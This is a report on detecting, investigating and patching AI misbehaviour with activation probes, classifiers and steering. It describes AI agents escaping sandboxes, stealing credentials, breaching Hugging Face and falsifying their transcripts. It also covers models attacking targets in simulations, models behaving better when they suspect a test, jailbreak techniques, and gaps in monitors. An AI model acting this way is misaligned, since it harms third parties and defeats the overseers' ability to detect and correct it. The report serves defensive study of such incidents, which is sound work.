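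AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the other models they compared and that Anthropic's newer models behaved better, but they dispute why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models' reasoning mentioned one much more often.

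In Anthropic's September simulations, which counted a wider range of severely harmful actions, the rates were 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The ordering is similar, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. Neither set of rates is a forecast of what the models would do for customers.

Activations could help resolve this disagreement. An investigator with the weights could look for a direction that represents being tested, remove it, and rerun the scenarios. If the newer models still refused to attack, that would support the training explanation. If their attack rate rose towards Mythos 5's, that would support AISI's concern. The investigator would need to check that removing the direction hadn't also removed something else, such as the model's caution about strangers' computers.

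### The Hugging Face breach

The outside investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach had much less access. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the message board, but METR could not query the main model. The investigators could reconstruct much of what the models had done and how the models had justified it, but they could not ask the main model a question partway through a run, add a reminder and resample, or recompute its activations. When a company withholds a model's weights, outside investigators are as limited as they would be if the weights had been deleted.

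OpenAI had the model and later replayed the incident, but neither it nor METR has reported using activations as evidence. Anthropic's agreement with METR for the September incidents is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permits staff to share confidential information. METR will be able to test causes itself only if it can also run the models.

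### Do activation tools help an auditor?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to activations helps an investigator find a hidden behaviour. The study used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

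| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling what a user might write, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools read only text. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

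Some of the failures came from the investigating agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence in a separate test and still not help the agent, which might neglect the tool, fail to separate signal from noise, or not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A person experienced with features might do better. The result is also less discouraging for incident response, where an investigator knows what the model did and can read its activations from the moment it did it. In the study, the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, and the autoencoder features came from 50 generic prompts.

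The benchmark did not include natural language autoencoders. The most similar tool it tested was the activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations in words. The agent using the oracle beat the chat-only agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours, which made the oracle one of the two best activation tools. Natural language autoencoders might do better. But in Anthropic's September assessment, investigators had these autoencoders, the full transcripts and the model's weights, and still got their clearest answers by editing text and watching what the model did next. An operator with limited time should probably start with such edits too, and use activations to suggest causes to test or to check a model's account of itself when there is reason to doubt it.

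## Containing and patching the failure

Operators usually have to act before they know what caused an incident. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025, it knew how the model was misbehaving but not why. A quick repair can limit the harm while staff work on a lasting one.

### Eight repairs

The table lists the main repairs from fastest to slowest. The times are rough estimates for an operator that has prepared for them.

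| Repair | Time and reach | What it needs | What it can break | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the request | Seconds; one conversation | A live alert and a way to halt output | A legitimate job, perhaps half finished | Halt test sessions and check that pending commands stop too |
| Change a threshold | Minutes; all traffic the monitor covers | Saved scores from recent traffic | Harmless requests just above the new threshold | Count the saved harmless exchanges it would flag |
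| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours; every conversation | A clear instruction | Tone and unrelated tasks | Rerun the incident and ordinary conversations with both prompts |
| Add a detector | Hours to a day; one kind of harm | Harmful examples and similar harmless ones | Harmless requests on the same topic | Replay benign traffic, then run a trial without blocking |
| Steer activations | Hours to a day; all conversations, or those a detector picks | Access to the model's internals and a suitable direction | Coherence and refusals | Run capability and safety tests at several strengths |
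| Retrain the monitor | About a day; everything it covers | Labelled data for old and new threats | Detection of older threats | Test old threats, new threats and benign traffic |
| Roll back the model | About a day; all users | An earlier version with its own monitors | Improvements made since then | Rerun the incident on the earlier version |
| Retrain the model | Weeks; all users | A suspected cause and new training data | Any other behaviour, and existing probes | Repeat the full launch tests and try variants of the incident |

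Stopping a request has the fewest side effects, but it doesn't undo what an agent has already done. A lower threshold helps only if the monitor gave the missed attacks higher scores than ordinary traffic. If the threshold was 0.8 and the attacks scored 0.6, lowering it to 0.5 would catch them. But if they scored 0.02, like most harmless requests, the operator needs a new detector.

A company that rents access to a closed model can end sessions, edit its own prompt, add a text monitor, and perhaps return to an older version if the provider still offers one. It can't steer the model's activations or add a probe.

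### A new misuse pattern, found in the morning

Suppose a courier company tells an operator at 9 a.m. that criminals are using the operator's model to write text messages in the courier's name. The messages ask people to pay a small delivery fee on a fake website. The operator suspends the accounts it can identify and now wants to stop other people from doing the same.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such updates to a text classifier sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The classifier has 1.7 billion parameters and checks both prompts and answers. The table shows the paper's times applied to the courier case, beside estimates for a probe.

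| Step | New probe | Updated text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Staff confirm the pattern and collect at least 30 examples (2 hours) | The same |
| Labels | Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples and check the labels (8 hours) | The same |
| Training | The operator runs the examples through the current model and trains a probe on the activations (under 1 hour) | The operator fine-tunes the classifier on the new and earlier data (6 hours, or 14 with a corrective second stage) |
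| Replay on benign traffic | The operator runs saved conversations through the model again | The operator runs the saved text through the classifier |
| Trial without blocking | The probe scores live traffic on one model version | The classifier scores live traffic on every model |
| Release | The operator installs the probe for that model version | The operator replaces the old classifier everywhere |

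The probe would be ready for replay at about 8 p.m. and the classifier at 1 a.m. The probe trains quickly, but this saves only about five hours because both monitors need labelled examples, and preparing those takes most of the time. An operator that already had a scam probe might move faster by adding a few dozen hand-labelled examples, which was enough to improve McKenzie and colleagues' probe.

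The harmless examples should include real courier messages and articles that warn about delivery scams. When Sangfor's system covers a new category of harm, it generates harmless examples on the same subject as the harmful ones. It also checks whether the current classifier flags too much or too little, and keeps all examples the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. The original classifier caught only 43% of harmful requests for help with gambling. It caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless ones. After the updates, it caught 99% of the harmful gambling requests and 98% of the harmful role-play prompts, and flagged less than 2% of the harmless ones in each category.

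For the replay, a simple formula gives the number of conversations the operator needs. If a detector flags none of n harmless conversations, the operator can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about

3 / n

With 3,000 conversations, the limit on the false alarm rate is 0.1%, and with 30,000 it is 0.01%. At 10 million exchanges a day, a rate of 0.01% could mean 1,000 false alarms. The saved conversations must also resemble current traffic, which is one reason to run a live trial afterwards. During the trial, staff read a sample of the flags while a temporary measure, such as a line in the system prompt, provides some protection.

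Adding a probe leaves the older probes unchanged, but each one adds false alarms. Ten probes that each flag 0.1% of harmless traffic could together flag as much as 1%. Retraining a classifier, by contrast, can make it worse at detecting older threats. Sangfor's system releases an update only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any older one. Each update is compared only with the previous version, so small losses could accumulate over many updates. Over the six updates in the study, however, F1 on the earliest threat fell only from 96.7%, just after the update for that threat, to 96.2%.

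### Updating text guards from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that operators prepare to block new jailbreaks quickly, since no defence stops them all. They tested this with six jailbreak strategies and five defences. They gave each defence a few successful attacks and had a language model make about 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar ones. The best defence was a fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 that classified the text of the user's input.

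After one example of each strategy, the success rate fell by 99.6% for further attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for variants that the classifier had not been trained on. In one case, the training attacks hid requests in a Caesar cipher or in numerical character codes, and the variant used Morse code. Search patterns written by a language model also blocked the familiar attacks well but did much worse on variants. Across familiar attacks and variants, 12% succeeded against a classifier trained without the generated attacks and about 1.3% against one trained with them.

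Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. That result may be optimistic, because the fine-tuning used ordinary requests from the same public collection as the test. The experiment also assumed that somebody had already noticed the successful attacks. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

Later systems apply such updates repeatedly. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) trained one guard on ten attacks in sequence, and with full training it blocked all ten. But the guard adapts only when a prompt looks unusual. Ming and colleagues tested it on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which looks like ordinary text. It never adapted, and its F1 was 19%. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) adds new jailbreaks and summaries of attack research to its knowledge bases on a schedule such as weekly or monthly.

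Sangfor's results come from customer traffic, where its classifier needed updates for 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The automated system handled 14 of them. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and passed it to staff. Staff had previously spent 40 to 90 hours on each threat and handled three or four a month. The system covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it would miss an attack that builds up over a conversation.

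Ming and colleagues also tested the updates on three published jailbreaks kept out of training. F1 rose from 75% to 94%, from 82% to 97% and from 71% to 92%. The updates therefore worked on other attacks of the same kind, but they did much less for unrelated threats. The update for requests rewritten in classical Chinese raised F1 on territorial misinformation only from 22% to 25%.

### GAVEL: rules over activation-level concepts

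Security teams have long shared rules for recognising suspicious network traffic and files, using tools such as Snort and YARA. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, apply this idea to activations. They trained a detector for 23 concepts, including creating content, making threats and telling the user to click a link. An operator combines these with AND, OR and NOT. The phishing rule, slightly simplified, is

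create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information)

For each concept, GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short examples. The researchers asked the monitored model to revise each example while thinking about the concept, and recorded activations from its middle and later layers as it wrote. They then trained a small recurrent network on these activations to give every token a probability for each concept. In most of the tests, a concept counted as present if its probability had passed its threshold anywhere in the conversation, and a rule fired when all the concepts it required were present.

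An operator that wants a score instead of a yes or no can use the geometric mean of the k concepts a rule requires:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

Two concepts at 0.9 give a score of 0.9, but if one is at 0.01, the score falls to about 0.09, so one strong concept can't make up for a missing one.

In the courier case, the operator could write the rule "create content AND tell someone to click AND payment tools" within minutes, because all three concepts already exist. If the operator had saved the probabilities for these concepts, it could test the rule on last month's traffic without running the model again. But a genuine request from a courier to pay customs duty could also satisfy the rule. To exclude it, the operator might need to add a new concept, such as impersonating a company, by writing a few hundred more examples and retraining the detector.

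Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, using synthetic conversations. For each kind, they also generated 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones let through.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Related harmless conversations flagged |
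|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 96% | Under 1% |
| Classifier trained on activations from each kind of misuse | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 (text) | 93% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service (text) | 69% | 0% |

GPT-4 matched GAVEL when the researchers told it what to look for. After they diluted the harmful content with harmless chat, GPT-4 caught only 12% of conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% of the election propaganda, while GAVEL caught more than 85% in every category. GAVEL also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although its examples were in English. Rozenfeld and colleagues did not test attacks that suppress the concepts themselves, which they leave to future work.

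The false positive rate was much higher on some ordinary conversations. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of those in the public collection UltraChat and 0.8% of those in another, DialogueSum. The rules may explain part of this. The election propaganda rule requires only that the model is creating content and that electoral politics is involved, so a neutral article about an election could trigger it. The rate also seems to depend on the set-up, because GAVEL's chosen signal flagged 14% of harmless e-commerce conversations in a separate comparison of internal signals. An operator would need to narrow the rules before using them to block customers.

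Even so, GAVEL would help reviewers, because an alert identifies the rule and the tokens that triggered it. The rules and written examples can also be reused with a new model, though the detector, like any probe, needs retraining. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) described GAVEL as still a research project in July 2026, when researchers were about to present it at the Black Hat security conference.

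### Steering when a detector fires

A detector can also trigger steering. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, used one direction to recognise harmful requests and another to make the model refuse:

new activation = activation + gate × strength × refusal direction

The gate is 1 if the activation meets the condition for a harmful request and 0 otherwise. Steering every conversation made the models refuse harmless requests too. With the gate, steering mostly affected responses to harmful requests.

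| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Most of the experiments take less than an hour to set up, so this is plausible as a same-day repair. But at 10 million exchanges a day, each extra percentage point of refusals affects up to 100,000 harmless requests a day. The harmless requests in the test were also general instructions, which are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. When Rozenfeld and colleagues adapted the method's detector for comparison with GAVEL, it flagged 60% of their related harmless conversations. Lee and colleagues found that rules can conflict, for instance when one removes refusals for a subject and another adds them elsewhere.

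Later methods intervene more selectively. *GAPS* (2026) has a separate gate for each number in the activation and changes only those that currently look more like the unwanted behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) sets a minimum along a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character:

new activation = activation + max(0, minimum − projection) × direction

The projection measures how far the activation lies along a direction of length 1. With a minimum of 5, a projection of 2 rises to 5 and a projection of 7 stays the same. The researchers had to apply minimums at several layers at once to get a useful effect. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums set on English conversations don't transfer to other languages, so an operator should test the repair in every language its customers use.

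### Persona vectors and their side effects

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic introduced a method for finding these vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of the trait. Software uses the description to produce contrasting examples, then finds the direction by difference in means, the technique Goodfire used for reward hacking.

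An operator can subtract the sycophancy vector from the model's activations while the model is answering. The operator can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering. If the vector already supplies the sycophancy during training, fine-tuning is less likely to build it into the weights.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three open-weight models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned them on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100% on their scale. The table shows the trait's strength after training with the strongest steering, and the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that succeeded without and with that steering.

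| Model | Trait | Trait after steering | HarmBench attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

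Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. The effect was mostly beneficial here, perhaps because steering counteracted damage from the fine-tuning data, but an operator wouldn't have expected it. General knowledge scores varied by no more than 2.1 points, so a capability test would have missed the change. One safety test wouldn't have been enough either. On Qwen2.5-14B, steering against sycophancy left the HarmBench result unchanged but raised compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark from 42% to 59%.

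Subtracting the vector during use reduced both traits to below 6% on all three models, but Tang and colleagues tested this on the original models, which had much less of each trait to begin with. The answers usually stayed coherent, except on Llama with the hallucination vector, where coherence fell to 40% at the highest strength. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

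*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a similar repair that uses text. The training prompts include a request for the unwanted trait, which the operator leaves out when the model is in use. In one experiment, this did not significantly affect capability. Harmful answers increased slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

### Symptoms and causes

OpenAI's April 2025 response to ChatGPT's flattery included a new system prompt, a temporary workaround that reduced the symptom while the faulty model was still running, and a rollback, which removed the cause by taking that model out of service. Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts. The old one told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the problem, although the change had suggested it did.

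The rollback withdrew all the changes at once, so it removed the cause from ChatGPT without anyone having to identify it. It also withdrew work on memory and fresher data that OpenAI had intended as improvements. The flattery could have returned if OpenAI had trained the next version with the same mix of rewards. Besides adding sycophancy tests, OpenAI planned an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some updates before launch.

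A later fault, in which OpenAI's models mentioned goblins far too often, shows the same difference more clearly. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI traced the fault to a reward signal associated with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and developed the same fault, so OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt to discourage it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* includes a command that runs the model without the goblin instructions.

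Blocking is often the right permanent repair for misuse. A model that can write a genuine courier message can also write a fake one, and training away that ability would harm honest customers. For a fault or an unauthorised action, blocking the behaviour leaves the model's tendency in place, and it may appear in a form that the monitor misses. Retraining might remove the tendency, but if the developer rewards the model for not triggering the monitor, the model may only learn to evade it.

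### Testing whether a patch generalises

To show that a patch works beyond the original examples, an operator needs new attacks from people or models that had no part in making the training data. Peng and colleagues' altered attacks and Ming and colleagues' published jailbreaks are tests of this kind. The GAVEL results are weaker evidence, since GPT-4.1 wrote both the concept examples and most of the test conversations. The operator also needs enough attempts, because even if 50 new variants all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%. Some of the testers should know about the patch and be free to adapt their attacks to it.

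To check whether retraining removed a cause, the operator can switch off the temporary prompt and filters in a closed test and repeat the incident. If the behaviour returns, those measures were still suppressing it. If an investigation linked the fault to a particular feature, the operator can also check whether that feature still activates on new prompts, provided the retraining did not use that feature.

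After release, the operator should count user reports as well as alerts, because alerts can also fall when a monitor starts to miss the behaviour. In the courier case, the courier could report how many fake messages its customers still receive, but that number would stay high if the criminals had switched to another company's model.

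## What production use has shown

Google and Anthropic run probes on their customers' traffic, the Japanese internet company Rakuten runs a detector built on features, and OpenAI runs probes on traffic inside the company. All four have published more about how these monitors performed in tests than about what they catch in daily use.

Each source of data on a monitor's performance has limits. Customer traffic contains attacks and ordinary requests in their true proportions, but the operator never learns about many of the attacks the monitor misses. Internal traffic has the same problem, and staff send few of the requests that criminals would. Replaying records of past incidents through a monitor lets the operator count the misses, but only for incidents that somebody had already noticed. Laboratory tests have known answers, but someone has usually written the attacks for the test.

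| Monitor | Where it runs | Where the main published figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's layered monitoring | Internal traffic | Replays of recorded incidents |
| Anthropic's probe for weapons misuse | Customer traffic | A month of scoring customer traffic without acting on the scores, and paid attackers |
| Anthropic's cyber probes | Customer traffic | Transcripts of incidents in evaluations |
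| Google's cyber probes | Customer traffic | Prepared attacks, and harmless prompts that include some real user traffic |
| Rakuten's feature detector | Customer traffic | Synthetic messages and real customer messages, before deployment |

### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI published an account of its monitoring on 29 October 2026. The system looks for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by models used internally, early enough for responders to step in. Probes screen the traffic first. According to press coverage of the account, a reviewing model then reads whatever the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest, and passes suspicious cases to investigating agents and finally to people.

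The random sample gives the reviewing model much more to read. If the probes flagged 1% of the traffic, the model would read about 6% of it instead of 1%. But the sample lets OpenAI estimate how many problems the probes miss. Suppose that in one month the later stages confirmed 40 real problems among the flagged cases and 2 in the sample. Since the sample covers a twentieth of the unflagged traffic, that traffic probably contained about 40 problems, which would put the probes' recall at about 50%. Because this estimate relies on only two sampled cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 90%.

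The sample can also catch a long incident without any help from the probes. If the system samples exchanges independently, it has only a 5% chance of picking a single harmful exchange, but for an incident that lasts 50 exchanges, the chance of picking at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face left about 1,300 transcripts. Even if OpenAI samples whole transcripts, a 5% sample would have included about 65 of them, so the reviewing model would almost certainly have received some even if the probes had flagged nothing.

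OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has red-teamers attack it, and audits current internal traffic. An earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, and some behaviour that they hadn't. Matching employee reports is a fairly weak test, because employees report only what they happen to notice.

### What the replays measured

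According to press coverage, the system flagged 79.6% of the recorded incidents as urgent. In a replay of one of them, the Hugging Face breach, it reportedly raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach itself.

Neither figure measures the probes alone, because a probe produces a score and a later stage has to decide whether a case is urgent. Detection also reportedly varied greatly with the choice of reviewing model. If the 79.6% describes the whole chain, at least that share of incidents must have passed the first screen, either because a probe flagged them or because the random sample included them. If the test started with the reviewing model, the figure does not measure the probes at all.

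In the Hugging Face replay, the warning of more than a day probably came from text monitoring, since OpenAI's technical report on the breach attributes it to the company's monitor of written reasoning. Henry also points out that OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could not query the research model behind most of the breach. Unless OpenAI had saved the activations or later regained access to the model, it could not have run a probe on that model's part of the incident. It could still have run probes on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, or on another model given the transcripts to read.

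The timeline in OpenAI's technical report is consistent with the press figures if the escape was the one on the night of 9 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the shared software store. Around the same time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning, and responders let the run continue |
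| 8 July | Agents in the resumed tests reached the public internet |
| 9 July, at night | An agent with full control of the machine hosting its sandbox bypassed the network controls |
| About 30 minutes after the escape | The replayed system raised its alert |
| 10 July | An agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and shared them on the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
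| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI began containment |

An alert on the night of 9 July would probably have come before the agents had the 14 credentials, when stopping them was still easy. But staff might have dismissed it. People at OpenAI had seen signs of the same behaviour in May and June, and the tests went on. In early July, the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI also built the system after it knew what had happened, so a replay of this incident is an easier test than the next incident will be.

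The transcripts are slightly unreliable. The agents had looked for ways to edit or delete their records, and Henry reports that METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All of these were small, but METR couldn't rule out better ones that it had missed. A replay has only the surviving record, while a text monitor in a live run could read each passage as the model produced it, before the agent had a chance to change it.

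### Monitoring customers' agents at OpenAI

OpenAI also monitors agents that its customers build. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions when a mistake could do serious damage, such as when an agent transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system checks whether the agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly. This is text monitoring, and the guide doesn't mention probes.

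The review runs asynchronously, so an action may finish before the monitor reacts. Whether OpenAI can then stop the agent depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. An agent's task usually takes many requests, and OpenAI can block the next one only if it can tell that the request continues the same conversation. It can tell when the customer uses OpenAI's methods for preserving reasoning between requests, keeps a connection open, or has OpenAI compact the history. Customers who use the same interface without any of these can receive alerts, but the system won't stop their agents automatically. The monitor doesn't cover requests through Chat Completions, another OpenAI interface, although other safety checks do.

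An alert gives the customer little to investigate with. It identifies the concern by category at most, with no transcript or report, and the category can be missing for customers who have asked OpenAI to retain no data. The alert can also indicate that the request was paused, but this means only that OpenAI registered a block. The customer still has to check whether the agent stopped and what it had already done. OpenAI therefore advises customers to keep their own records of requests and tool calls.

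False alarms can cause harm because OpenAI offers no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. For example, a mistaken flag halfway through a database migration could leave the customer with half the data moved.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the model's own alignment as the main way to avoid harm from misaligned behaviour in large external deployments, and monitoring mainly as a way for OpenAI to get a better view of what its models do wrong. According to the card, OpenAI was still investigating activation monitoring as an alternative in September 2026. A month later, the company described probes as the first layer of its internal system.

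### Anthropic's and Google's probes

Anthropic has run probes for cyber misuse on its released models since early 2026. The most informative public figure on them comes from its September assessment, in which cyber classifiers using probe scores flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript tested. Those transcripts were full of open hacking, so the figure doesn't measure how often the same probes flag a customer who is repairing a server or testing a company's defences with its permission.

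Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% on customer traffic is for its system against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and the cyber probes may not do as well. Kramár and colleagues explain that harmful cyber requests closely resemble valuable defensive work and look somewhat like ordinary programming, which is much more common. By contrast, very few customers have an ordinary reason to ask for anything that resembles instructions for a nerve agent.

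Kramár and colleagues at Google state that their research informed the "successful deployment" of probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini, but the figures they report come from tests. Some of the harmless prompts in those tests were real user traffic with personal information removed, and others came from capability evaluations or were synthetic. The false positive rates therefore reflect production conditions more closely than the recall does, because recall was measured on prepared attacks.

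The researchers write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. They suggest combining probes with measures that look at users as well as single requests. The probes read only users' input, so the results don't apply to an agent that does something harmful after an innocent request.

Some failures in use happened because a monitor wasn't applied, and had little to do with its quality. OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning wasn't running in July, and a setting at Anthropic left contractors' chats unmonitored. Laboratory tests don't measure this kind of failure because researchers make sure the monitor is on. An operator could look for it by sending a known harmful test request through every product and internal tool each day and checking that an alert arrives.

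### Rakuten's detector for personal data

Rakuten wanted to remove personal data from users' messages to its AI agents before any other system processed them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the detector the two companies built and tested. It had to be cheap enough to run on every message, work in English and Japanese, and miss very little personal data. The companies trained it on synthetic examples because they didn't want to use real users' personal data.

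The detector reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, not those of the model that answers users. Llama 3.1 8B is a small open-weight model that processes the same messages alongside the main one, an arrangement called a sidecar. A sparse autoencoder breaks the sidecar's activations at layer 12 into 32,768 features. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

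A sidecar lets a company run an activation monitor even if it rents a closed model. Henry recommends it as a partial answer for such models and calls it a proxy. The sidecar has only the text to work from, so, like any text monitor, it can't detect something that the main model represents but never writes down. This limit hardly matters for finding phone numbers, since a phone number is either in the text or not. The sidecar also loses part of the usual cost advantage, because Rakuten has to run a second model on every message.

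When the researchers moved from synthetic examples to real customer messages, the feature detector held up better than probes on plain activations, including attention probes. This surprised them, because earlier studies had mostly found that features gave no advantage and did worse on unfamiliar data. They suggest that the shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than those in earlier studies, and that the smaller autoencoder, the labelling of individual tokens and the Japanese text may also have helped. On English text alone, the plain probe was not worse. Features may therefore be worth trying when an operator can't train on its real traffic, but one deployment isn't enough to settle whether they generally work better than plain probes.

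The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the sidecar, as a text classifier for the same task. It matched the feature detector when a monitor had to mark exactly the right tokens, and had higher recall when marking half of an item was enough. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is the better choice for some uses, but argues that the sidecar lets an operator add more detectors at almost no extra running cost and without making the existing ones worse. That would matter to a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but it doesn't make the sidecar better at the one task in the study.

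Goodfire emphasises comparisons between the detector and prompted language models. The detector's F1 was 96%, against 51% for the same Llama model when researchers prompted it to find the personal data. At comparable accuracy, the detector cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1. The savings would be smaller against the small fine-tuned classifier, which is also cheap to run.

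Staff from Goodfire and Rakuten wrote the account together, so the vendor's commercial interest matters here too. Goodfire's sales page gives the savings as 15 to 500 times, while the research account gives 10 to 500. The sales page also lists Anthropic among Goodfire's investors. None of this makes the results wrong, and the account, to its credit, also reports the comparison that the detector lost.

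Rakuten deployed the detector because of these results, so they date from before it went into use. An F1 of 96% still leaves work for an incident team. If precision and recall were both 96%, the detector would miss 400 of every 10,000 pieces of personal data, and only later monitoring could show whether the real number was higher. Goodfire adds that the features behind the detector's decisions seem easy to interpret, but it doesn't report those results, which would have been useful for assessing whether features can help people judge an alert.

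### What developers have not published

There appears to be no public case of a probe being the first to detect an incident in customer traffic. In the best-documented incidents, the first signs came from users' complaints, security tools and searches of text. Probes may still have stopped many attacks that were never made public, because a developer that blocks a request and bans an account has little reason to write a report about it. It can also be hard to tell whether a probe changed the outcome. Where a system adds a probe's score to a text classifier's, as Anthropic's does for weapons, both may have contributed to a refusal, and the developer would have to recalculate the decision without the probe to find out.

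No developer appears to have published how many false alarms its probes raise each day on customer traffic. Anthropic's refusal rate for weapons misuse comes closest, but it isn't a false positive rate and it describes the combined system. OpenAI's October account covers what its monitors find in internal traffic. Even exact numbers for internal traffic would be a poor guide to customer traffic, where attackers and harmless requests that look suspicious are both more varied.

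Public sources also don't seem to report the time from a probe's alert to containment. OpenAI's limits of 35 seconds to halt output and 30 minutes to dismiss an alert describe only what the system and its rules allow. In July 2026, about a day passed between the final alert and the first containment, and no published account describes a probe being involved in that step.

No developer appears to have traced a repair in a released product to evidence from activations either. Anthropic came fairly close when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. In tests that Henry describes, the model took the harmful action in none of 100 tempting scenarios, but in more than 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. Anthropic then steered the model away from directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. With some of these directions, the model took the harmful action in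 up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, while steering along random directions didn't have this effect. Reading and changing the activations therefore showed that the perfect score depended partly on the model's suspicion. Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even at its worst the steered model did no worse than its predecessor. The experiment helped Anthropic interpret a test result, but it didn't repair a fault that customers had met.

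Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, since an attacker could use a probe's threshold or training examples to evade it. Monthly figures would reveal much less. A developer could publish the number of alerts, the share that people confirmed, and the median time to containment, separately for probes and text monitors. Incident reports could also state which monitor raised the first alert and whether the others flagged anything. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour, already sets out what each such report will include. A line about the monitors would fit easily into that format, and a few dozen reports with that line would be better evidence about probes in production than any of the replays so far.
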